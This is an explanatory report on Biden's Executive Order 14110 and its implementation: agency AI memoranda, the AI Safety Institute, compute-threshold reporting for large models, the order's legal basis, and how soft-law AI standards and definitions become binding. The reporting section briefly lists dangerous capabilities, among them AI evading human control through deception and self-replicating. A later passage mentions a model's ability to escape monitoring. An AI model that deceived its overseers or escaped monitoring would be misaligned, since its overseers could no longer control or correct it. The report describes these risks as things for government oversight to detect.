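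An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. This was a weak point because section 10.1 made the same officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency as well as managing its risks. M-24-10 also did not cover AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum.

A second memorandum, M-24-18, dealt with buying AI. Section 10.1 had given OMB 180 days after the first memorandum to bring government contracts into line with it, and OMB issued M-24-18 on the last day, 24 September 2024. Agencies often need a supplier's help to test a system properly, so M-24-18 required them to obtain from suppliers the information they would need for the minimum practices. It also required them to avoid becoming dependent on a single supplier. For new contracts, it was to apply to calls for bids issued from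 23 March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order.

### From infrastructure guidelines towards mandates

Section 4.3 was the order's most direct attempt to turn voluntary guidance into binding law. It covered critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and banks, much of which is privately owned. The plan had three steps, which Stanford HAI tracked in a public spreadsheet of the order's requirements.

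Agencies responsible for each sector first had 90 days to assess how AI might make its infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks. In January 2024, the White House announced that nine agencies had sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security. Most of the assessments were not made public, which is understandable because a list of weaknesses in the electricity grid would help an attacker.

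The Department of Homeland Security then had until 27 April 2024 to work the NIST framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. It published the voluntary guidelines on 26 April.

The third step was the most important. By 22 December 2024, 240 days after the guidelines, the president's national security adviser and the OMB director were to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" towards making the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, mandatory.

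The order required officials to start the process of mandating the guidelines but set no date for finishing it. An agency could impose the guidelines on a private water company or pipeline only if a statute gave it power over that subject. The order also did not bind some of the most relevant regulators, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity transmission, are independent agencies.

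An agency that proposed a rule on the day of the deadline would also have had only 29 days before the order was revoked on 20 January 2025, far less time than public comment and a final rule normally take. The guidelines were still voluntary when the order was revoked.

### The US AI Safety Institute

The order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute, the best-known body to come out of this period. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute, part of NIST, on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Congress had not created it by statute. The order had given NIST difficult technical work, including writing guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or behave dangerously. According to NIST's companion document, the institute was to continue the efforts the order had started.

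The institute got its first leaders in February 2024, along with a consortium of companies, universities and other groups to advise on testing. In July it published draft guidelines on how developers could prevent misuse of powerful models, and was still revising the draft in January 2025.

The institute's most concrete work was testing AI models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, assessing their abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. They published the results in November and December.

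The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not demand a model or block its release. But the institute gave the government first-hand experience of testing the most capable models of the time, which written guidance could not provide.

### How much agencies had done by January 2025

Nobody outside the government checked every requirement up to the revocation. Stanford researchers compiled the fullest independent record by comparing White House announcements with other public evidence. They marked a requirement as implemented only if they found sufficient proof apart from the White House's fact sheet, such as a published report or an official launch. They marked it as in progress if the work was partial or its extent was unclear.

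The White House declared all 21 requirements due in the order's first 90 days complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 of them (52%) as fully implemented, judged eight to be in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of 69 (71%) after 180 days. It was last updated in June 2024, so it has no comparable figure for the order's final seven months.

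These percentages are minimums, because agencies may have finished work that they did not publish. Some secrecy was reasonable, as with the infrastructure assessments, but in other cases it is harder to defend. For example, the Department of Transportation was supposed to have set up a new working group on AI, but the researchers found no evidence of it beyond the White House's announcement.

GAO reviewed internal documents and interviewed officials, so it did not have to rely on public records alone. It selected 13 requirements on managing AI and hiring specialists, and found by June 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all of them. The report made no recommendations, and Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible, told the news site MeriTalk that this is rare.

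The perfect score covers requirements that were easier to meet than much of the order, because GAO picked ones that were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables. Two of the 13 only required officials to *consider* something, such as giving priority to AI projects in a technology fund. GAO also counted work as "fully implemented" even if it was finished late. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, was due to issue a framework for speeding up security approval of AI products for government use in January 2024, but finalised it on 27 June.

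Even so, agencies did much better than they had under earlier AI directives. In a December 2022 study, Stanford HAI could verify compliance with less than 40% of the requirements in two executive orders from Trump's first term and a 2020 statute. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies that had not fully met earlier AI requirements.

The evidence on M-24-10 runs until October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), published three days before the revocation, covers 266 agencies. Of the largest agencies, 86% had published a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a statement about their use of AI. Only 12% of the agencies covered by a comparable requirement in Trump's 2019 order had published their plans.

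Of the 42 agencies that filed plans, 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how they were putting safeguards into practice. The study ended before the 1 December deadline for the minimum practices, so it cannot show whether agencies tested their systems or switched any off.

### Objections to the order

Critics attacked the order for various reasons, and the Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal it. The platform called the order dangerous and criticized it for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

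The complaint about ideology mainly concerned civil rights. Biden had written that his administration would not tolerate AI that disadvantaged people already denied equal opportunity, and he linked the order to an earlier one on racial equity. Section 10.1 asked agencies to look for "disparate impacts", unequal results for different groups that can arise without intent to discriminate. Many conservatives reject that standard because they think the law should punish unequal treatment rather than unequal results.

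Supporters could answer that agencies already had to obey anti-discrimination law, and that a system that makes more mistakes about one group is a worse system. That answer is strong for errors, such as a face-recognition tool that misidentifies Black travellers more often. It is less convincing when a system is equally accurate for every group but its results still differ between groups, and the dispute is then about what fairness requires.

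The order's breadth was easier to criticize. Besides AI safety, it dealt with visas for skilled workers, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, robocalls and radio spectrum. Its defenders could point out that AI affects all of these, and that each task went to a department that already handled the subject. About two thirds of the requirements were also in three sections, on safety, innovation and the government's own use of AI. But the breadth made progress harder to measure, because a new working group and a possible mandate for the power grid each counted as one requirement. A high completion rate could therefore hide slow progress on the tasks that mattered most.

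The order burdened agencies, and two thirds of their compliance plans mentioned obstacles, most often a lack of money, staff or technical infrastructure. Of the Chief AI Officers whom agencies had publicly named, 89% already had another main job, such as running the agency's computer systems. About 65% of agencies had asked Congress for no specific AI funding for 2025, although the Stanford researchers note that an uncertain budget may have played a part. The best argument for the tight deadlines is the researchers' earlier finding that agencies carried out tasks from previous AI orders considerably more often when the tasks had deadlines.

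Others objected that Congress, not the president, should set the rules. Biden partly agreed, and when he signed the order he called on Congress to pass legislation. A bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024, but Congress had passed no general AI law by January 2025. The administration could reasonably argue that it should not wait. A statute did not guarantee action either. Congress had told OMB in 2020 to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and OMB had not done so when GAO checked in December 2023.

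A president can revoke an executive order but not a statute. Two weeks after Biden issued Executive Order 14110, Stanford researchers suggested that its short deadlines might reflect a push to finish as much as possible before his term ended, since his successor could cancel it.

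## The reporting duty for companies training the largest models

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies building the most powerful AI models to report their activities to the government. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model, and the section did not require them to test one.

### Who had to report, and what

A company had to report if it was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or had shown that it intended to. The order, as published in the Federal Register, defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, worked in many contexts and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order's examples were helping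 non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so one that could explain how to make a nerve agent counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

The company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. Weights are the values of the model's parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's knowledge. Finally, the company had to report the results of red-team tests and any steps it had taken to fix the problems they revealed.

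NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state actors make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This left a gap, because a company that had not tested whether its model could help make a biological weapon had no result to report.

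The duty to report computing clusters was broader. Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included data centre owners who trained no models, so the government could in principle check developers' reports against those of the data centres they used.

### The thresholds and their arithmetic

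Nobody can apply most of the definition of a dual-use foundation model before the model exists, because developers find out what a model can do by training and testing it. The government needed a criterion that worked earlier. Section 4.2(b) told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the defence, energy, diplomatic and intelligence chiefs, and to update them regularly. Until then, the duty applied to:

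- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and network connections of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines

Developers can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of data it learns from:

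training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers split text into tokens, which are short pieces such as words or parts of words. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

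6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38% of the threshold, so Meta would not have had to report one of the most capable open models of its time on the basis of its training compute. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to exceed the threshold with a model of the same size.

The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one. A model with 10 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The usual reason for the lower threshold is that a specialised model might help someone design a pathogen even if it was trained with far less computation than a general chatbot needs. But the threshold fits awkwardly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires training on "broad data" and at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained mainly on protein sequences hardly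 meets the first requirement and may fall far short of the second. Section 4.2(b) covers "any model" above the threshold, but a company could have argued that its small biological model was not a dual-use foundation model.

The cluster threshold concerns speed rather than a total. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a law firm's summary, gives it as 100 exaflops. Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision then common in training, so a cluster at the threshold would need roughly 100,000 of them. Chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second:

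10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A cluster just large enough to report could therefore train a model just large enough to report in about a month, and could reach the biological threshold in 42 minutes. A company with a cluster a quarter of that size could train a reportable model in about 116 days, and would have to report the model but not the cluster.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

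The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), best known for controlling exports, was responsible for collecting the information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned.

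The survey took place once, but Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis". In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October.
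2. BIS would send the company questions about its training, weights, red-team results and other safety matters.
3. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this for seven further quarters before it could stop.

Six months' notice is useful because a training run might take only one month. With it, BIS would usually have known about a run before it started.

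The proposal covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. BIS noted that a university could count as a company. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the survey to take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Companies that refused would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen.

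BIS also revised the thresholds:

| | Interim threshold, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Unchanged |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
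| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

The faster network requirement would have excluded some older clusters. Dropping the location condition would have covered more clusters, because a company could no longer avoid reporting by splitting a closely connected cluster between two buildings.

BIS defined training to include both the initial training on large amounts of data and fine-tuning, the later stages in which developers adjust a model's behaviour. But it did not make clear whether a company had to add together the operations used in each stage. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the initial training and 4 × 10^25 for fine-tuning. The total is above the reporting threshold, so the company would have had to report under Biden's wording, which concerns the computing power used to train the model. Under the BIS proposal, which concerns a "training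 run", the company could arguably have treated the stages as two runs, both too small to report.

The public could comment until 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

Section 4.2(a) did not apply to foreign companies with no US presence, even if they rented American computers over the internet. Biden dealt with such customers separately, directing the Commerce Department in sections 4.2(c) and (d) to propose regulations for US cloud companies.

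Under section 4.2(c), a cloud company would have to report when a foreign customer used its service to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run, at a minimum. Cloud companies would also have to stop supplying foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. Section 4.2(d) would require these resellers to verify each foreign customer's identity and record their name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which they used the account.

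The interim test for these reports was narrower than the one for American developers. A foreign customer's model counted only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold, while either condition was enough for American developers. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a very large model slowly on a smaller cluster without meeting the test. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on cloud customers in January 2024, but it too was unfinished when the order was revoked.

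Biden based these provisions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, not the Defense Production Act. The 1977 law lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. In April 2015, President Obama issued an order declaring an emergency over malicious cyber activity. Trump extended it to cloud services in an order on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, and Biden built on both orders.

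The two statutes suit different problems. The emergency powers would have been a poor basis for section 4.2(a), because an American company that trains its own model in Texas has no foreign customer. The Defense Production Act mainly concerns what American industry can supply, which has little to do with who rents a server from abroad. Using both also meant that a court could have struck down one requirement without affecting the other. One weakness of the emergency powers was that the emergency concerned hackers, and most foreigners who train a large model have no plans to hack.

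### Did the Defense Production Act allow the demand?

Biden cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section, but BIS later identified section 705 as the provision it relied on. That section lets the president obtain from "any person" information that may be necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It expressly covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which regularly uses it to survey industries about their staff, finances, supply chains and research.

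BIS justified applying section 705 to AI by saying that manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that more powerful models could improve all of these. It argued that the government therefore needed to know which companies were building such models, whether it should support them, and whether the models were reliable enough for military use and safe from sabotage. BIS justified asking about dangerous capabilities by arguing that American industry had to prepare for enemies who might use the same models to develop weapons.

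The main objection is that Biden used the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies, to supervise a new technology. Asking how many companies can build advanced models is a normal way to assess industrial capacity, but asking whether a model can replicate itself is closer to the work of a safety regulator, which Congress had not created for AI. The proposed rule also had no end date, whereas a study normally finishes. An opponent could add that almost any technology matters to defence somehow, so the Bureau of Industry and Security's reasoning would let the president demand regular safety reports from most of American industry.

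Two Supreme Court decisions would have helped a company that sued. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the court required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

Even so, the government probably had the better case for collecting basic facts, such as who was training large models and where the clusters were. Section 705 explicitly covers collecting information and gives the president discretion over what is necessary. Biden was also asking for much less than Truman, who seized steel mills without statutory authority. A few hundred hours of paperwork for at most 15 companies is hard to describe as a question of great economic importance. The demand for red-team results was more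 vulnerable, although unreliable equipment is a defence problem that BIS could reasonably want to know about. The permanent quarterly rule was probably the weakest part.

No court ruled on the question before the revocation. Companies had little reason to sue over a confidential survey, particularly those already sharing models voluntarily with the US AI Safety Institute.

### Does training compute track danger?

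Compute thresholds have the advantage that people can check them before training starts. A developer has to choose the model's size, prepare the data and reserve the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how many operations a run will take. The government can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run. Tests of what a model can do come later, and their results depend partly on how hard the testers try.

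A high threshold also exempts most developers. BIS said in September 2024 that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and that small companies could not normally afford to train a model above that threshold. Covering a harmless model by mistake does little damage when the only consequence is a report.

Missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one, and training compute was always a rough guide to danger. It leaves out the computing power a model uses after training, when it works through a difficult problem for a user, and the compute that went into a larger model whose outputs a developer uses as training data. The biggest problem is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

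In December 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published strong evidence that a threshold based on training compute can miss highly capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies agree on common limits to development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records. Under the 2023 threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report those models on the basis of their training compute, although they were far more capable than anything that existed when Biden signed the order.

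Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers have a model attempt tasks and reward it for good results. The comparisons are imprecise because companies use different data to measure loss and Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way.

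These results count more against limits based on the first stage of training than against the BIS threshold, since BIS counted fine-tuning as training. But counting every stage would not have solved the problem. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that its figure already includes reinforcement learning.

In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training costs, suggested that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, Anthropic would have had to report them, even if most Claude models fell below that threshold. Some of the computing clusters it used would probably have had to be reported too, whether Anthropic or a cloud company owned them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026,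 compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of a company's compute goes into experiments and serving customers, so its total can grow enormously while individual training runs stay below the reporting threshold.

Nesov also estimated that new training methods in 2026 roughly tripled what a developer could get from the same compute. A model that once needed 10^26 operations would then need only about 3.3 × 10^25. A regulator would have to lower the threshold to that level to keep covering equally capable models, and lower it again after the next improvement.

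Anthropic wants a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed a California law that uses the same figure, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals, but the comparison is hard to check because other companies keep their figures secret.

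A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered Llama 3.1, whose training used almost four times that many. It would also be much easier to cross by accident or with an unremarkable model. About 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilisation could reach it in 29 days, a tenth of the number needed to reach 10^26 in the same time. As chips improve, more universities and ordinary companies would have to file reports, and BIS's estimate of at most 15 companies would soon be too low.

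Another option is to look at how much compute a company uses for research as a whole. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software depends on both researchers' labour and the compute available for their experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own contribution explains less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that the result supports regulations that restrict research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but the argument draws attention to total research compute, which a threshold for single training runs doesn't measure. The order's duty to report computing clusters came closer to covering it, because the duty applied however the owner used the hardware.

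Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to companies' internal processes. These measures are more closely related than compute to the dangers that worried Biden, but some are available only after training. The government can still use a compute threshold to decide whom to question beforehand, if someone keeps it up to date. Section 4.2(b) gave the Secretary of Commerce that task, and in September 2024 BIS proposed keeping the 10^26 threshold.

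## How non-binding texts become binding law

The 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 lost its force in January 2025, but California's legislature wrote the same figure into a statute later that year. Scholars say a norm "hardens" when wording from a non-binding text enters a binding one. This can be deliberate, as when governments draft a recommendation hoping it will lead to a treaty, or almost accidental, as when someone drafting a bill needs a definition and copies a good one.

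### Why governments choose soft law

In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal published an influential explanation of why governments choose hard or soft law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise their scheme, which rates a legal text on three scales:

- **Obligation:** whether it legally binds anyone
- **Precision:** how exactly it sets out what people must do
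- **Delegation:** whether a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply it

The hardest law rates highly on all three, and a text becomes softer as it weakens on any of them. A treaty with vague duties and no court is therefore partly soft, although a judge would still treat it as binding.

Soft law is quicker and easier to negotiate, because governments argue less over words that no court will enforce. They give up less control over sensitive subjects and can skip ratification, which for a US treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. These advantages matter most when many states are negotiating, when the facts are uncertain, or when some states would gain much more than others. The UNESCO Recommendation is a good example, since 193 states had to agree on a technology that changed greatly within a year. Governments may also promise more when a breach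 has no legal consequences. A treaty that banned mass surveillance outright would probably have attracted far fewer states.

Hard law makes a government's promises more believable because breaking them has more serious consequences. Courts can settle what an unclear clause means, and people can use the law against their own government. States tend to accept the added burden when cooperation would bring large benefits and each state would be tempted to cheat.

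Abbott and Snidal thought soft law was often valuable in itself. In later work they described how it can also lead to a treaty. Other scholars add that this becomes more likely once experience has reduced uncertainty and governments broadly agree. Abbott and Snidal also described two routes that begin with a treaty. Governments can sign a broad framework convention and make it more precise later, or a few states can make an agreement that others join over time.

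### When soft and hard law work against each other

Shaffer and Pollack object that this account understates conflict. Governments that dislike an existing law may promote a new text to undermine it. If they lack the votes or the power for a rival treaty, they often settle for soft law. Such conflict is most likely when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burdens of cooperation and several international bodies deal with the same subject, which lets each state choose the one that suits it.

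Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. The US relied on the binding rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), while the EU promoted rules elsewhere that gave more weight to precaution. The dispute spread to the Codex Alimentarius, a set of voluntary international food standards. WTO law presumes that a national food rule is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard, so governments had much more reason to fight over the wording of those standards. Codex gained legal influence, but its discussions lost some of the ease and technical focus that make soft law attractive.

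A similar conflict could arise over AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, while the risks fall on every country. A government that hosts the developers has more to lose from strict rules than one that only uses their products. Agreement on a voluntary text is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would accept it as law.

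### From a recommendation to a treaty

To turn a recommendation into a treaty, governments must first agree to negotiate one. They must then rewrite advice about what states "should" do as obligations, sign the result, ratify it and, in many countries, pass a law to apply it at home. The process can stop at any step. Negotiators can keep it going by weakening the obligations, but the treaty may then require little more than the recommendation did.

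The main AI treaty so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the convention as the only binding text among the international AI instruments it reviews. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it, but signing alone does not make a state a party. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

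The convention's obligations are principles that each state carries out through its own law, and states can choose how to deal with private companies. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, it is strong on obligation and weak on precision. It was also negotiated by a much narrower group than the UNESCO Recommendation was. According to Schwab and colleagues, 11 states from outside the Council of Europe took part, none of them from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia.

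### Conditions in public purchasing

A government can make a voluntary standard binding on its suppliers without passing a law by putting the standard in its purchasing rules. Officials copy it into the call for bids and the contract, and the winning company agrees to follow it. If the company doesn't, it has broken the contract, and the government may be able to withhold payment or end the deal. Private buyers can use such clauses too. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) argues that soft law can promote responsible purchasing of AI.

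Using government contracts to enforce a standard fails if officials leave the clause out or never check whether the supplier complies. It is also weak when a government badly needs a product that only one company sells. Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a developer that does not want government customers can ignore the standard. A new administration can also rewrite the purchasing rules, as Trump's did with the OMB memorandum on buying AI.

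In Japan, purchasing has given non-binding guidance considerable influence. The government's 2026 guideline on buying AI creates no legally enforceable duty, but Schwab and colleagues found that its provisions read as requirements. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through sourcing and bidding. The same guideline might have much less effect in a country where companies routinely challenge their regulators.

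### Statutes that refer to a voluntary standard

Legislatures often name an existing standard instead of writing technical rules themselves. They must also give the standard a legal effect, either by making compliance compulsory or by offering a benefit for it, such as a defence in court. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, companies that follow official European standards are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Some US state laws refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

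Citing a vague standard in a statute does not make it more precise. A company could follow NIST's flexible framework carefully and still release a system that many people would consider dangerous. The legislature also has to choose between citing a fixed edition, which will become outdated, and citing whatever edition is current, which lets a standards body change the effect of the law without a legislative vote.

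Choosing the standard is also hard. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from just four bodies and warns that soft-law efforts overlap and compete. Once a standard is chosen, regulators may still need to write detailed rules before companies know what to do. Of the 101 legal and policy instruments that Schwab and colleagues examined, only six were regulations made under a statute.

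### Standards as a measure of reasonable care

Courts can give weight to a voluntary text that no legislature has adopted. A person suing for negligence tries to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, and the hospital had not tested the system on patients like its own, as a widely used standard recommends. The patient's lawyer could use the standard as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done, but would still have to prove that the lack of testing caused the harm.

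Meeting a standard does not guarantee protection from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise decide that an AI industry standard is inadequate.

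Regulators can act sooner than courts because they don't have to wait for someone to sue. Schwab and colleagues studied five sets of guidance on AI in finance, none of which created a statutory duty. They still classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable, because the regulators who issued them already supervised the companies. A supervisor is likely to question a bank that ignores its advice. India's document contained none of the enforceable provisions, because an advisory committee had written it.

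Something similar happened in Chile, where the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but an expert interviewed for the study said chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

Supervisors have much more power over companies that use AI than over those that build it. The study found 97 provisions in sector-specific laws and guidance. Only four concerned evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of those four was enforceable.

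### Copied definitions: the case of "AI system"

A definition is the easiest part of a voluntary text to copy because it imposes no duties by itself. It gains legal effect when a legislature enacts it and attaches duties to the defined term. Many copied definitions are never enacted. IAPP's *International Definitions of Artificial Intelligence*, a table by an association of privacy professionals, lists a 2023 Brazilian bill that defines AI partly by its ability to "infer" how to achieve objectives. That bill was still in committee in July 2026. UNESCO's description of AI was poorly suited to copying because it was open-ended.

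The wording that legislatures copied came from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments and is also non-binding. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans.

The US Congress used that sentence almost word for word in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, but applied it to "artificial intelligence" instead of "AI system". The definition is now in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions*, 2021). Congress dropped the OECD's next sentence, on autonomy, and added one describing how a system perceives its environment, turns what it perceives into models "in an automated manner", and uses the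 models to suggest information or actions. OECD (2022) slides describe much the same sequence, so the addition probably came from OECD work as well, although the statute cites no source.

Biden adopted the statutory definition in section 3(b) of the 2023 order. The text in the Federal Register cites section 9401(3) and repeats it in full, with trivial changes in punctuation. This kept agencies from having to work with two definitions, but the wording went out of date on 8 November 2023, nine days after Biden signed the order, when the OECD replaced its definition. The old OECD definition did not mention content such as text and images, a gap Biden had covered with a separate definition of generative AI.

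The OECD added "content" to its definition to make clear that it covered generative AI. It also replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones because, as its blog post *What is AI?* explains, people train a language model to imitate human writing and may not know which objectives are implicit in the data. The revised definition gives more prominence to the input from which a system "infers" its outputs. The OECD added "adaptiveness" because some systems keep changing after release, so a regulator may learn little from a test that a system passed a year earlier, on its first day.

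The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, both from 2024, follow the revised wording closely:

| | OECD 2019 | US statute 2020 | OECD 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| Operation | Can "make" outputs | Can "make" outputs; perceives, models and infers | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs | "infers" how to generate outputs |
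| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Same three | Same three and content | Same three and content | Same three and content |
| Effect | "influencing" | "influencing" | "can influence" | "can influence" | "may influence" |
| Environments | "real or virtual" | "real or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" | "physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Not mentioned | Systems "vary" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary" |
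| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems "vary" | System "may exhibit" it | Systems "vary" |

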